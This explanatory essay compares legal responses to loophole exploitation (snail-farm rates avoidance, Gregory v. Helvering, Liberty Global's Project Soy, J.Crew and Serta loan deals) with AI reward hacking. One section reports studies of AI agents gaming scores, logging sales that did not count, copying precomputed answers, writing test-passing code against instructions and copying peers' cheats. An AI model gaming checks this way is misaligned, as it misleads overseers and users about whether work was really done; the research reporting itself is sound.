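# How legal institutions limit loophole exploitation after the fact, and which of their methods could work for AI agents

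## What is a legal loophole, and when is its exploitation bounded?

A legal loophole is a gap between the words of a rule and its purpose that lets someone follow the words while defeating the purpose. Tax statutes, contracts and regulations all contain such gaps, and people constantly find them. Institutions usually limit the damage afterwards. Courts interpret the rule in light of its purpose, enforcement agencies take back the gains, and legislatures rewrite the text. These responses can take years. They were developed for people and firms, and it is an open question how many of them can work on AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by acting through tools, accounts or other software with little step-by-step direction.

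For example, business rates, an English property tax, apply to empty offices as well as occupied ones, but farm buildings and fish farms are exempt. Some landlords of empty offices have let them to small companies that bring in boxes of snails and claim to be farming. Westminster City Council raided two such buildings in London's West End and found sealed boxes that supposedly held snails, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Council cracks down on snail farm business rates avoidance schemes*. TaxProf Blog's *Snails, Empty Boxes and Pop-Up Charities* (2025) reports that one promoter told landlords he could cut the rates on their empty property by 93%, and that the council is now seeking more than £286,000 from his companies.

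The council thinks the legal claim is hopeless and that the organisers know it. It believes the government's Valuation Office will never grant the exemption, but it must still go through the steps of winding up the shell company behind each farm. If the council is right, the organisers can profit from the delay without winning the legal argument. Snail farms kept appearing even after a court ruled in 2021 that a lease for a snail-farming business was a sham. Ross Martin's *No business rates relief for sham snail farm* mentions that ruling in its report on a later claim in Liverpool.

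An exploit is a course of action that uses a loophole for gain; here it consists of the lease, the boxes and the claim for exemption. Lawyers also distinguish avoidance, which lowers tax within the letter of the law, from evasion, which breaks the law, usually by concealment. A landlord who lets an office to a tenant really breeding snails for sale is avoiding tax, while one who knowingly reports a nonexistent farm is evading it. Many schemes fall between these two cases, and their promoters may not know whether a scheme is avoidance or evasion until a judge has examined the facts.

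Ex ante measures, such as drafting, licensing and testing, come before the conduct. Ex post measures come after it and include Westminster's raids, winding-up proceedings and money claims. A patch, which is an amendment to a rule, contract form or AI system that closes a known exploit, is also ex post. Parliament could patch the farm exemption to exclude snails in office blocks, but that would not stop the promoter's next plan. He has already said it will use pop-up charity shops and a loophole in rules meant for tiny charities.

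### Why drafters leave gaps

Even careful drafters leave gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why contracts are almost never complete, and most of them also apply to statutes. Drafters cannot imagine every situation. Thinking through and writing down the ones they can imagine costs money, and more complex terms cost more to enforce. Courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

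Some gaps are deliberate. Parties who expect to know more later may prefer to renegotiate then, or to let a better-informed judge fill the gap. Closing a gap also causes problems, because wording tight enough to stop the abuse tends to catch honest people as well. An exclusion for snails, for example, would hit genuine snail breeders. Requiring a minimum number of snails would spare the breeders, but promoters would just buy more snails.

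The most influential economic analysis of this choice is *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992). Kaplow defines a rule as a law whose content is set in advance ("60 mph"), and a standard as one that leaves someone to judge afterwards what it required ("a reasonable speed"). Rules usually take more work to create, because the lawmaker has to find the right answer before anyone acts. Standards usually take more work to use, because each person must guess what a court would decide, and the court must then decide it.

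Whether a precise rule or a vague standard is cheaper depends on how often it is applied. Suppose a rule costs F more to write than a standard, but each application of the standard costs c more than an application of the rule. Over N applications, the rule is cheaper when N × c is greater than F. With invented figures of £2m for F and £5,000 for c, the break-even point is 400 applications. Drivers choose a speed many millions of times a day, so it is cheaper to set a numerical limit once. An unusual corporate reorganisation may happen twice in a decade, so drafting a rule for it would mostly waste effort.

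Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do than when its content is settled only after they have acted. The same clarity helps anyone looking for a loophole, because they can plan around a text fixed in advance. Adding detail does not change this. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is and when that detail is set as separate questions, and a thousand-page tax code is still a set of rules.

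Legal systems therefore tend to use both, with rules for ordinary conduct and a standard for cases in which someone has followed a rule's words but defeated its purpose. Courts apply anti-abuse doctrines of this kind to tax schemes. Westminster has asked for one in a statement reproduced in Comsure's *Snail farms run out of central London offices*. It wants a general clause on business rates avoidance and evasion, instead of having to chase one scheme after another. Kaplow's arithmetic also suggests when such a standard would become hard to sustain. A standard costs more than a rule each time it is applied, which is tolerable while exploits are few. If exploiters could produce thousands of different schemes, no single scheme would recur often enough to justify the cost of writing a rule, and the total cost of judging them one at a time would keep growing.

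### How far reward hacking resembles loophole use

AI researchers have met the same problem in reward hacking, where an AI system scores well on the measure it is trained or tested on without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, from a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never completed the course, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

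AI models also exploit loopholes outside toy games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading 2025 models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, a sales agent on the last day of the quarter could reach its quota only by logging sales that did not count. Every model took the unintended action at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) did so 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

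Reward hacking and loophole use have the same basic cause. Someone writes down a measure that stands in for a purpose, the measure falls short of it, and a capable optimiser exploits the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for the gap almost one for one. Like legal drafters, designers of reward functions (the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training) lack foresight, save effort, and want things they cannot specify. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) takes the parallel further by testing language models on simulated regulations seeded with ten types of loophole.

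A contract can be as incomplete as a robot's reward function, but courts and social norms complete it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function contains nothing about vases. A human worker whose contract pays per box, and also doesn't mention vases, walks around it. She knows that a court or an employer would read a duty of care into the contract, and that she might lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke the vase. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between law and the written principles that developers now give their models. Law has interpretive methods, precedent and amendment for dealing with ambiguous text, while a principle such as "uphold fairness" comes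 with a few short scenarios.

A second difference, knowledge of a rule's purpose, has weakened. A tax adviser knows what an exemption is for, whereas the boat agent had no notion of a race. More recently, the AI evaluator METR gave OpenAI's o3 model the task of writing fast code and caught it copying the answer that the scoring system had already computed. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), when the evaluators asked o3 whether its plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference.

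Some reward hacking also goes beyond what a tax lawyer would call avoidance. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, by the Harvard researcher Sumer Vaid (2026), reports experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, under instructions that forbade writing code just to pass it. Unlike the circling boat, which broke no instruction, an agent that wrote such code satisfied the automated check but broke a stated rule. This is closer to tax evasion that a careless inspector misses.

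Once a company puts an agent to work, both kinds of text apply. The agent can still satisfy its instructions in letter only, and its actions now also fall under statutes and contracts, which courts enforce, unlike its instructions. Those courts have authority over people and companies, in this case the developer, who trained the model, or the deployer, who put the agent built on it to work.

### A simple model of the loss

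Exploitation is bounded when the loss it causes stays within what the rule's purpose can bear. Four factors determine that loss:

loss = gain per exploiter per unit of time × number of exploiters × response time × (1 − recovery share)

Response time runs from the first use of an exploit until it no longer benefits the exploiter. The recovery share is the fraction of the gains or harm that someone later takes back or undoes. The formula treats the exploiter's gain as equal to the victim's loss. This is about right for tax but can be badly wrong elsewhere, since an agent that destroys a database may gain nothing.

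Two hypothetical cases show how the factors can offset each other. In the tax case, 200 firms each gain £1m a year from a scheme, the authorities take four years to shut it down, and they recover 80% of the money. In the agent case, 10,000 AI agents each make £50 an hour from a flaw in a market's rules, and the operator stops them after 72 hours but recovers none of the money.

| | Tax case | Agent case |
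|---|---|---|
| Gain per exploiter | £1m a year | £50 an hour |
| Number of exploiters | 200 | 10,000 |
| Response time | 4 years | 72 hours |
| Gross gain | £800m | £36m |
| Recovery share | 80% | 0% |
| Loss | £160m | £36m |

The tax authorities are almost 500 times slower than the market operator, but the state loses less than five times as much. This is mainly because it recovers money from the scheme, which would otherwise have cost £800m. For the same loss, an institution that recovers 80% of the gains can take five times as long to act as one that recovers nothing. At 90% it can take ten times as long, and at 99% a hundred times.

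The agent case has no such slack. Together the agents take £500,000 an hour, about 22 times the firms' combined rate, and every hour counts in full. They would pass the tax case's £160m after 320 hours, a little under two weeks, and would take about £17.5bn if left running for the same four years. An operator that cannot recover the money can reduce the loss only through the other factors. Stopping the agents after one hour instead of 72, for example, would cut the loss from £36m to £500,000.

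Deterrence reduces the number of exploiters. Each firm in the tax case gains £4m and keeps £800,000 after recovery. If its advisers charge £1m for the scheme, the firm loses £200,000, so a firm that foresees this will not use the scheme. If only 20 of the 200 firms go ahead, the total loss falls to £16m, even if the authorities act no faster and recover the same share of the money. A penalty on top of repayment has the same effect. The calculation depends on what firms expect. A firm that thinks it will escape notice expects to keep the whole £4m, and one that must repay in four years without interest still benefits from having the money until then.

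The factors also affect one another. Promoters can directly lower the recovery share, for example by using a shell company with no assets. Longer delays allow more money to disappear and more people to copy the scheme. The snail farms had been in Westminster for about three years when the council issued the statement that Comsure reproduces.

AI agents also copy each other's cheats quickly. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In a separate experiment, 96% of agents copied a teammate's cheat that the shared record marked as accepted, and 68% still copied it when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because the audit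 changed a label and took nothing away from any agent. Copying also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a developer's training may limit the number of exploiters before any institution has to react.

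## How can a court cancel a tax scheme that follows the letter of the law?

A court can cancel such a scheme by applying an anti-abuse doctrine. The main one in American tax law is the economic substance doctrine, under which courts disregard transactions that do nothing except reduce tax. It grew out of a 1935 Supreme Court decision, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used it to refuse a $2.4bn deduction, even though the government did not dispute that the company had followed the code's wording. The UK Parliament passed a comparable rule in 2013.

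### Gregory v. Helvering

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend equal to their full value.

She took a longer route. According to LexPlug's *Gregory v. Helvering*, she created a new company, Averill Corporation, on September 18, 1928. On September 21, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all of its own shares to her. On September 24, she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares, its only asset. She immediately sold them for about $133,000 and reported a capital gain of about $76,000, which was taxed at a lower rate.

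Each step complied with the Revenue Act of 1928. Under the Act, a transfer of part of one company's assets to another counted as a reorganisation if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Gregory owned all of Averill, so the transfer qualified. Shareholders owed no tax on shares they received under a plan of reorganisation, so she owed none on the Averill shares. When she dissolved Averill, the Act treated her as exchanging its shares for its assets, which produced a capital gain instead of a dividend.

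Gregory won before the Board of Tax Appeals but lost in the appeals court, according to Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering*. She lost again in the US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a little over six years after the transactions. The justices agreed that taxpayers may reduce or avoid tax by any means the law permits, and they set her motive aside. They asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". Averill did no business in its six days of existence, and Gregory never intended it to. The justices concluded that she had merely moved shares from a company to its owner, in a transfer "masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

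American judges still disagree about how far this reasoning goes. It may only be an interpretation of the word "reorganisation", which does not naturally describe setting up a paper company for six days. Or it may let courts disregard any transaction whose only real effect is to save tax. The narrower reading is of little use against a scheme whose steps the tax code defines in purely formal terms.

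### The test in section 7701(o)

For the next 75 years the doctrine existed only in court decisions, and the appeals courts applied it differently. Some upheld a transaction that had either a real economic effect or a business purpose, others required both, and a third group weighed various factors. In 2004 the trial judge in *Coltec* wrote that using the doctrine against a taxpayer who had complied with the code would violate the separation of powers. A higher court threw out that decision, but the tax scholar Bret Wells, whom the Tenth Circuit cites, thinks the trial judge's ruling was one reason Congress put the doctrine into a statute.

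Section 7701(o) of the tax code settled the disagreement by requiring both elements. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if

- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax, and
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

Suppose a company sends $50m around a circle of its own subsidiaries and claims a tax loss at the end. The company is no richer or poorer, so the transaction fails on the first point. If it added a small but real investment, it might argue that its position had changed, but it would still have to show a substantial reason for the whole arrangement other than the tax loss.

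The words "where the doctrine is relevant" have caused most of the recent litigation. Under the statute, courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never passed section 7701(o), so they must look to older cases, none of which used the term. A House committee report lists some choices that Congress did not mean to disturb, such as whether to finance a business with debt or shares, and whether to operate abroad through a foreign company or an American one.

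Congress also created a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, which rises to 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the facts. A taxpayer can avoid most American tax penalties by showing that it acted reasonably and in good faith, for example by relying on a lawyer's opinion, but that defence does not apply to this penalty. *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) reports that practitioners call it a "strict liability" penalty because intent makes no difference once the transaction has failed the test. The disclosure must come with the tax return, as Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) explains, so a taxpayer cannot wait for an audit before disclosing the facts.

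The penalty makes a scheme less attractive, but only to a taxpayer who expects to lose. Suppose a scheme saves $10m in tax and costs $1m in fees, and the taxpayer puts the chance that a court cancels it at p. With a penalty rate of r, the expected gain in millions of dollars, ignoring interest, is

10 × (1 − p) − 10 × r × p − 1

Without a penalty, the scheme is worth trying unless p is above 90%. A 20% penalty lowers that threshold to 75%, and a 40% penalty lowers it to 64%. A taxpayer who expects a 50% chance of getting away with the scheme would therefore still try it under the 40% penalty.

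### Project Soy

Liberty Global, Inc. is the American arm of a telecommunications group with a British parent. In June 2018 its tax adviser, Deloitte, approached it with an idea for exploiting the previous year's tax reform, according to the trial judge's account in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (Jackson, 2023).

Before that reform, American companies generally paid no US tax on the profits of foreign subsidiaries until they brought the money home. The 2017 act taxes most of those profits every year, largely through a charge on "global intangible low-taxed income", or GILTI. It also added section 245A, which gives the American parent a deduction for dividends from foreign companies. Congress meant the deduction to apply only to earnings exempt from GILTI.

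The loophole arose because GILTI applies only if a foreign company has an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. An American owner could therefore sell a subsidiary a few days before that date, and the subsidiary's profits for that year would escape GILTI but still count towards the section 245A deduction. The law firm Davis Polk describes the loophole as a gap between the effective dates of the two provisions, but both courts describe it as this year-end mismatch.

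Liberty Global wanted to sell its 56.6% stake in a Belgian holding company to its British parent, which would produce a gain of $2.4bn. Under the tax code, the gain would count as a dividend, and be deductible, up to the holding company's earnings attributable to the stake. Those earnings were too small to cover the whole gain, so Liberty Global and its advisers designed a way to create more.

The holding company owned an operating business, Telenet Group, and a financing company that had lent money to Telenet Group. US tax law treated both as branches of the holding company, so debts between them did not exist for tax purposes. The plan, code-named Project Soy, went through sixteen versions, and the final one had four steps.

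1. Telenet Group reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6bn, which gave the holding company a claim on it for money.
2. The holding company bought the financing company from Telenet Group for $4. For tax purposes it now owned the loans to Telenet Group.
3. Telenet Group converted into a type of Belgian company that US law always taxes as a separate corporation. The debts now existed for tax purposes. US law also treated the holding company as having exchanged the business for shares and debt in a new corporation, at a gain of $4.6bn, although no outsider had paid anything.
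4. A Liberty Global subsidiary sold the stake in the holding company to the British parent on 28 December 2018, in return for a $3.2bn promissory note.

The four steps took four days. Jackson puts the total earnings from the first three at $4.8bn. A Liberty Global witness testified that the earnings available to cover the sale exceeded the gain by about $99m.

Liberty Global knew that the Treasury might close the gap. Its executives had heard that a regulation issued by the end of June 2019 could apply retroactively to the start of 2018, and the Treasury issued one that month.

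| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Liberty Global carries out Project Soy |
| June 2019 | The Treasury issues its retroactive regulation |
| October 2019 | Liberty Global files a return that follows the regulation, and pays the tax |
| December 2019 | It files an amended return claiming the full $2.4bn deduction |
| November 2020 | It sues for a refund of about $110m |
| April 2022 | Jackson holds the regulation invalid because the Treasury had not consulted the public first |
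| October 2023 | Jackson refuses the deduction under the economic substance doctrine |
| April 2026 | The Tenth Circuit upholds that ruling by two votes to one |
| August 2026 | The Tenth Circuit declines to rehear the case |

The appeal ruling came seven years and four months after the transaction. By then the rule meant to close the loophole had failed on procedural grounds, and the government won under a standard that was already in force when Liberty Global began planning.

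The delay did less harm than its length suggests, because Liberty Global had paid the disputed $110m before it sued. In a related case, the government sued the company for another $236m in tax and $47m in penalties. The parties agreed that the economic substance ruling would decide that case too, according to Holland & Hart's *Economic Substance Doctrine Nullifies Transaction* (2023). Since 2019, the government had held roughly a third of the about $346m in tax disputed across the two cases. It could pursue an established company for the rest in its own courts, rather than having to pursue empty shell companies.

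### Why the judges disagreed

Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose other than saving tax. It therefore conceded both parts of the test and argued only that the doctrine was not relevant to Project Soy.

Judge Michael Murphy, writing for the majority, rejected this argument. He held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. Jackson had already found that Project Soy separated the section 245A deduction from the safeguards Congress attached to it, and on appeal Liberty Global did not try to show that Congress had intended this result. Murphy accepted that Congress can choose to reward transactions with no economic substance, as it did with a special type of company for exporters, but he saw no sign that it had done so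 here.

Liberty Global also argued that its individual steps were ordinary business transactions of the kind listed in the House report. The majority replied that the transaction to be tested was Project Soy as a whole. The company had admitted that it would probably not have taken the first three steps without the fourth. Murphy wrote that if one ordinary step could protect a whole series, tax advisers would quickly learn to include one in every scheme.

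Judge Allison Eid dissented. She thought the majority had made the word "relevant" meaningless, because under its reading a court that finds an unintended benefit will always find the doctrine relevant. She concluded from the older cases that judges had used the doctrine to interpret particular statutory terms that depend on economic reality. In *Gregory* the term was "reorganization", and in later cases it was "indebtedness" or "loss". She argued that the doctrine has no role where the code makes a tax result depend on a formal choice.

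Her best precedent was *Cottage Savings* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed a loss on a sale that was meant to generate tax losses and did not substantially affect the taxpayer's economic position. The loss was real, and the taxpayer could choose when to take it. Eid saw the December sale the same way, because Liberty Global had made a real gain and the code let the owner choose when to sell. She also disputed the government's description of the earnings as artificial. The government admitted that it would have taxed them under GILTI if the sale had taken place on the last day of the year, and she did not see how they could be artificial on 28 December but real on the 31st.

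This is a good argument against the word "artificial", but it does not explain why Liberty Global created the earnings. No company would generate $4.8bn of taxable earnings from its own internal debts if it expected to pay the tax. As Jackson noted, the first three steps made economic sense only because of the mismatch, and looking at each step separately, as Eid did, leaves that out.

Eid is more persuasive about future cases. The majority did not explain how to identify an unintended benefit when a provision's purpose is unclear. This was easy in *Liberty Global* because Congress had passed the two provisions together and the company did not contest their purpose. The law firm Covington points out that, because of the company's admissions, the opinion also gives no guidance on how to apply the two-part test. By contrast, Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth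 Circuit* (2026) supports the majority's decision and calls the company's steps "farcical".

Liberty Global asked for a rehearing on 5 June 2026, according to Conventus Law. The Tenth Circuit refused on 17 August, with three of its twelve active judges voting to rehear (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, 2026). The company's only remaining option was the Supreme Court. In April, Davis Polk had thought it somewhat unlikely that the justices would take the case, because no other appeals court had yet disagreed with the Tenth Circuit on the point.

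### Patel and the meaning of "relevant"

The US Tax Court, which hears most disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had already sided with Eid on whether relevance is a separate question. Its case concerned Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon who set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. A business can deduct the insurance premiums it pays, and a small insurer can choose to pay tax only on its investment income. At the time, an insurer qualified as small if its premiums were below $1.2m a year. Patel's businesses could therefore deduct premiums that his insurers received tax-free.

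From 2013 to 2016, the businesses paid these insurers just over $4.5m. They also kept their commercial policies, which covered many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year. About half of each premium went into a shared pool, and much of that money came back in less than a year. In one email, Patel's assistant asked for the maximum amount that could go into the company.

The Tax Court disallowed the deductions in 2024 because the arrangement was not really insurance, so it needed the economic substance doctrine only to decide the penalties. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (Jones 2025), the court held unanimously that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question from whether a transaction passes its two-part test, expressly disagreeing with Jackson's ruling in *Liberty Global*. It then found the doctrine relevant because earlier courts had applied it to insurance. The closest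 precedent involved a company that had routed premiums to its own thinly funded subsidiary in Bermuda. Patel's arrangement failed both parts of the test. The court imposed a 40% penalty for 2014 and 2015, because his returns had not disclosed enough for the IRS to spot the problem, and a 20% penalty for 2016.

A judge following *Patel* compares a scheme with those in earlier economic substance cases, while a judge following *Liberty Global* compares its result with what Congress wanted. Most schemes would probably fail either test. The difference matters most for a new kind of scheme with no close precedent, which might be harder to cancel under *Patel*. But Jones adds that courts remain as free as they were before 2010 to find new uses for the doctrine. In May 2026, two weeks after the *Liberty Global* ruling, the Tax Court applied the 40% penalty to another doubtful insurance arrangement,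 a result the Federal Tax Procedure Blog (2026) called "not surprising".

### The British test

The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, is worded more narrowly. It applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes, but only if they are abusive. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in the circumstances. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. To apply the rule, a judge must conclude that no reasonable person could regard the taxpayer's conduct as reasonable.

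The Act lists some signs of abuse, including contrived steps and an intention to exploit shortcomings in the tax rules. It counts in the taxpayer's favour if the scheme follows an established practice that the tax authority, HMRC, had accepted. HMRC has the burden of proof.

HMRC must also consult an independent advisory panel before it applies the rule. Three panel members with experience of tax or business give an opinion on whether the arrangement was reasonable. Courts must consider the opinion but need not follow it. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel found against a scheme that paid employees in gold bullion. A taxpayer who loses under the rule pays the tax and, for arrangements since September 2016, a penalty equal to 60% of that tax. Taxpayers can avoid the penalty by correcting their returns before HMRC refers the case to the panel.

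If this test had applied to Project Soy, Liberty Global could have cited Eid's dissent as evidence that a reasonable person might accept the scheme. HMRC could have answered that the company set out to exploit a shortcoming in the law through a series of steps that it admitted had no other substantial purpose. HMRC would probably have had the better argument, but its case would have been less certain than the American government's.

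The British design gives taxpayers more warning, because an expert panel reviews a scheme before the penalty applies and other promoters can read its opinions. It also lets more borderline schemes survive. The rule covers the main national taxes but not business rates, so it does not apply to Westminster's snail farms.

### The case against such standards, and Weisbach's reply

Many business groups object to the American doctrine. Those that supported Liberty Global's request for a rehearing argued that the majority had given the IRS a "blank check" to challenge routine transactions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. The National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* compares the IRS's approach to "I know it when I see it". The penalty strengthens the complaint, because a company that misjudges a vague standard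 owes at least 20% on top of the tax, even if its lawyers advised in good faith that the transaction was lawful.

Eid objects on constitutional grounds that Congress should fix any gap it leaves in a statute, and that judges who do so are making law. This objection was stronger before 2010, when the doctrine was purely judge-made. That year Congress told courts to look beyond the wording in some cases, so the dispute is now about how many cases Congress meant.

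The legal scholar David Weisbach gave the main reply in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), which builds on Kaplow's point that it is not worth writing a rule for a transaction that rarely happens. Weisbach argued that a rare transaction becomes common if a rule taxes it too lightly, because advisers find it and sell it. A legislature that relies only on rules therefore has to provide for every odd transaction in advance, and each new rule gives advisers another boundary to work around. If it also has an anti-abuse standard, it can write simpler rules for ordinary transactions and leave the odd ones to the courts. The 2010 House report gives a similar reason for the doctrine, that a system of rules alone cannot "efficiently prescribe the appropriate outcome of every conceivable transaction".

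Weisbach also thought that critics exaggerate the harm that uncertainty does. Tax planning takes skilled work and produces nothing of value to society, so little is lost if uncertainty makes people more cautious about it. In Project Soy, for example, advisers in the United States and Europe spent half a year producing sixteen versions of a plan whose only substantial purpose was to reduce tax.

His argument is theoretical, and it depends on courts not applying the standard to ordinary business decisions. A company deciding whether to borrow or issue shares will consider the tax, and it should not need a lawsuit to find out whether that is allowed. The House report's list of protected choices was meant to reassure companies on this point. The Tenth Circuit held that the list could not protect Project Soy, but it did not decide whether a choice on the list is exempt when it stands alone.

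## What can a court do when one party exploits the wording of a contract?

A court can read the disputed words in their commercial context, resolve doubts against the party that drafted them, enforce a duty of good faith, or refuse to enforce penalties and grossly unfair terms. All of these tools are narrower than the economic substance doctrine. Judges in New York and England, whose law many international businesses choose for their contracts, are especially reluctant to rewrite a bargain between sophisticated parties.

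Like statutes, contracts have gaps because drafters cannot foresee everything. These gaps are harder to fill than those in tax law because a contract has no single purpose. Judges can look for the legislature's reason for writing a tax exemption, but a lender wants security while a borrower wants freedom to act. A judge who fills a gap in their contract may give one of them something it failed to win in the negotiations.

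### The tools and their limits

Courts mostly handle these cases by interpreting the contract. Judges ask what a reasonable person who knew the background would have taken the words to mean. If the words are clear, courts usually enforce them even when the result is harsh. In *Arnold v Britton* (2015), the leases of some Welsh holiday chalets set a yearly service charge of £90 that rose by 10% a year, which would take it past £550,000 by 2072. The UK Supreme Court enforced the clause, reasoning that judges should not rescue people from bad bargains. Singapore's highest court was similarly strict in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), holding an exchange to trades that computer programs had made at wildly abnormal prices.

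If real doubt remains about what a clause means, a judge may interpret it against the party that drafted it. This mainly helps consumers who sign an insurer's standard form, and does little for a company whose own lawyers helped negotiate the text.

The duty of good faith is the closest thing in contract law to an anti-abuse doctrine. New York courts imply it into every contract, and it forbids each party from depriving the other of the benefits of the agreement. But it cannot override an express term. English law has no general duty of good faith, although parties can write one into their contract and judges sometimes imply one into contracts that govern long-term relationships.

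Courts also refuse to enforce penalties, meaning sums for breach of contract that are out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. The rule covers only breach, so a drafter can often avoid it by permitting the act and charging the same sum for it. New York judges can also strike out unconscionable terms, but they generally look for unfairness both in the terms and in how the parties agreed to them, and a company with good lawyers will struggle to show both.

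### J.Crew moves its brands

Disputes over corporate loans have tested these limits repeatedly over the past decade. When a company already has a lot of debt, banks usually arrange its next loan and sell it in pieces to many investment funds. The funds share a claim on the company's assets, which serve as collateral. A majority of the funds can change most terms of the loan, but changing a few terms, called sacred rights, requires the consent of every affected lender.

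In December 2016 the clothing retailer J.Crew, which owed more than $2bn according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, began a transaction that moved over 70% of its trademark assets to a new subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. The subsidiary was "unrestricted", which meant that the loan agreement treated it almost as an outsider. Collateral transferred to it no longer secured the loan, and it could borrow against its assets without the lenders' permission. J.Crew used the trademarks to back new notes and swapped these for older unsecured notes that were about to fall due, which gave creditors who had ranked behind the lenders first claim on the trademarks.

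The agreement did limit how much J.Crew could invest in such subsidiaries. Such limits are weak when the asset is a trademark, because the borrower usually estimates its value. *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* (Buccola and Nini, 2024) gives the example of a company that moves $500m of intellectual property under a limit of $100m. Lenders challenged J.Crew and several later imitators, but the disputes always settled, and by early 2024 no court had ruled whether the basic manoeuvre was lawful.

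Law firms responded with the "J.Crew blocker", a clause that bars unrestricted subsidiaries from owning intellectual property that matters to the business. The clause is narrow, since a borrower can still move other assets to those subsidiaries.

### Serta moves some lenders ahead of others

In 2020, the mattress maker Serta Simmons used a different method, called an uptier, that doesn't involve moving assets. The company gets a majority of its lenders to approve new debt that ranks above the existing loan, and lets only those lenders exchange their existing loans for it.

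Buccola and Nini illustrate this with a $50m loan, of which lender B holds $30m and lender A $20m. B lends another $40m as top-ranking debt and swaps its old loan into that debt at full value, so it now holds $70m of top-ranking debt. If the company then fails with collateral worth $70m, B takes all of it. If only the new $40m had ranked first, A and B would have shared the other $30m in proportion to their old loans, with $12m going to A and $18m to B. The swap therefore moves $12m from A to B.

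Serta's 2016 loan agreement was supposed to prevent this. Its sacred rights included pro rata sharing, which required any lender that received more than its share to share the benefit with the rest. The two main exceptions, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, let Serta buy back loans through a type of auction or an "open market purchase".

The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) describes how two groups of lenders competed to do a deal with Serta. The losing group, which included Apollo and Angelo Gordon, had proposed a J.Crew-style transaction that would have put its new debt ahead of everyone else's. The winning group swapped more than $990m of its first-ranking loans for about $734m of higher-ranking debt, and some of its members lent Serta another $200m. The parties labelled the swap an open market purchase. The excluded lenders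 went to court three days after Serta announced the deal and offered the winners $30m to abandon it, but a New York judge declined to block it. The deal closed on 22 June 2020, two weeks after the announcement.

### Two rulings on 31 December 2024

Serta went bankrupt in early 2023, and the bankruptcy judge then approved the transaction. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling on 31 December 2024. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court relied on industry usage and held that the phrase refers to a specific "designated market", not to free competition in general. For Serta's debt, that was the secondary market for syndicated loans, so a private deal with chosen lenders did not qualify. The judges added that exceptions like Serta's "will often not justify an uptier", as Octus, a financial information company, reported. In February 2025, the court refused to rehear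 the case, according to Jones Day's *Fifth Circuit Rules that Serta Simmons Uptier Violated Credit Agreement* (2025).

On the same day, a New York state appeals court unanimously upheld a similar transaction by the telecoms company Mitel, in *Ocean Trails CLO VII v MLN Topco Ltd* (2024). Mitel's loan agreement allowed it to "purchase" loans "at any time" and did not mention an open market. The judges saw no reason why a company could not pay for a purchase with new debt. The excluded lenders also argued that the deal needed their consent, but the agreement required consent only from lenders who were "directly" harmed, and the judges thought the harm was indirect.

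The Mitel lenders' good-faith claim also failed. Sophisticated parties had written detailed rules on when lenders must receive equal treatment, so the court declined to read a broader promise into the contract. It reasoned that the parties could have banned such deals explicitly if they had wanted to.

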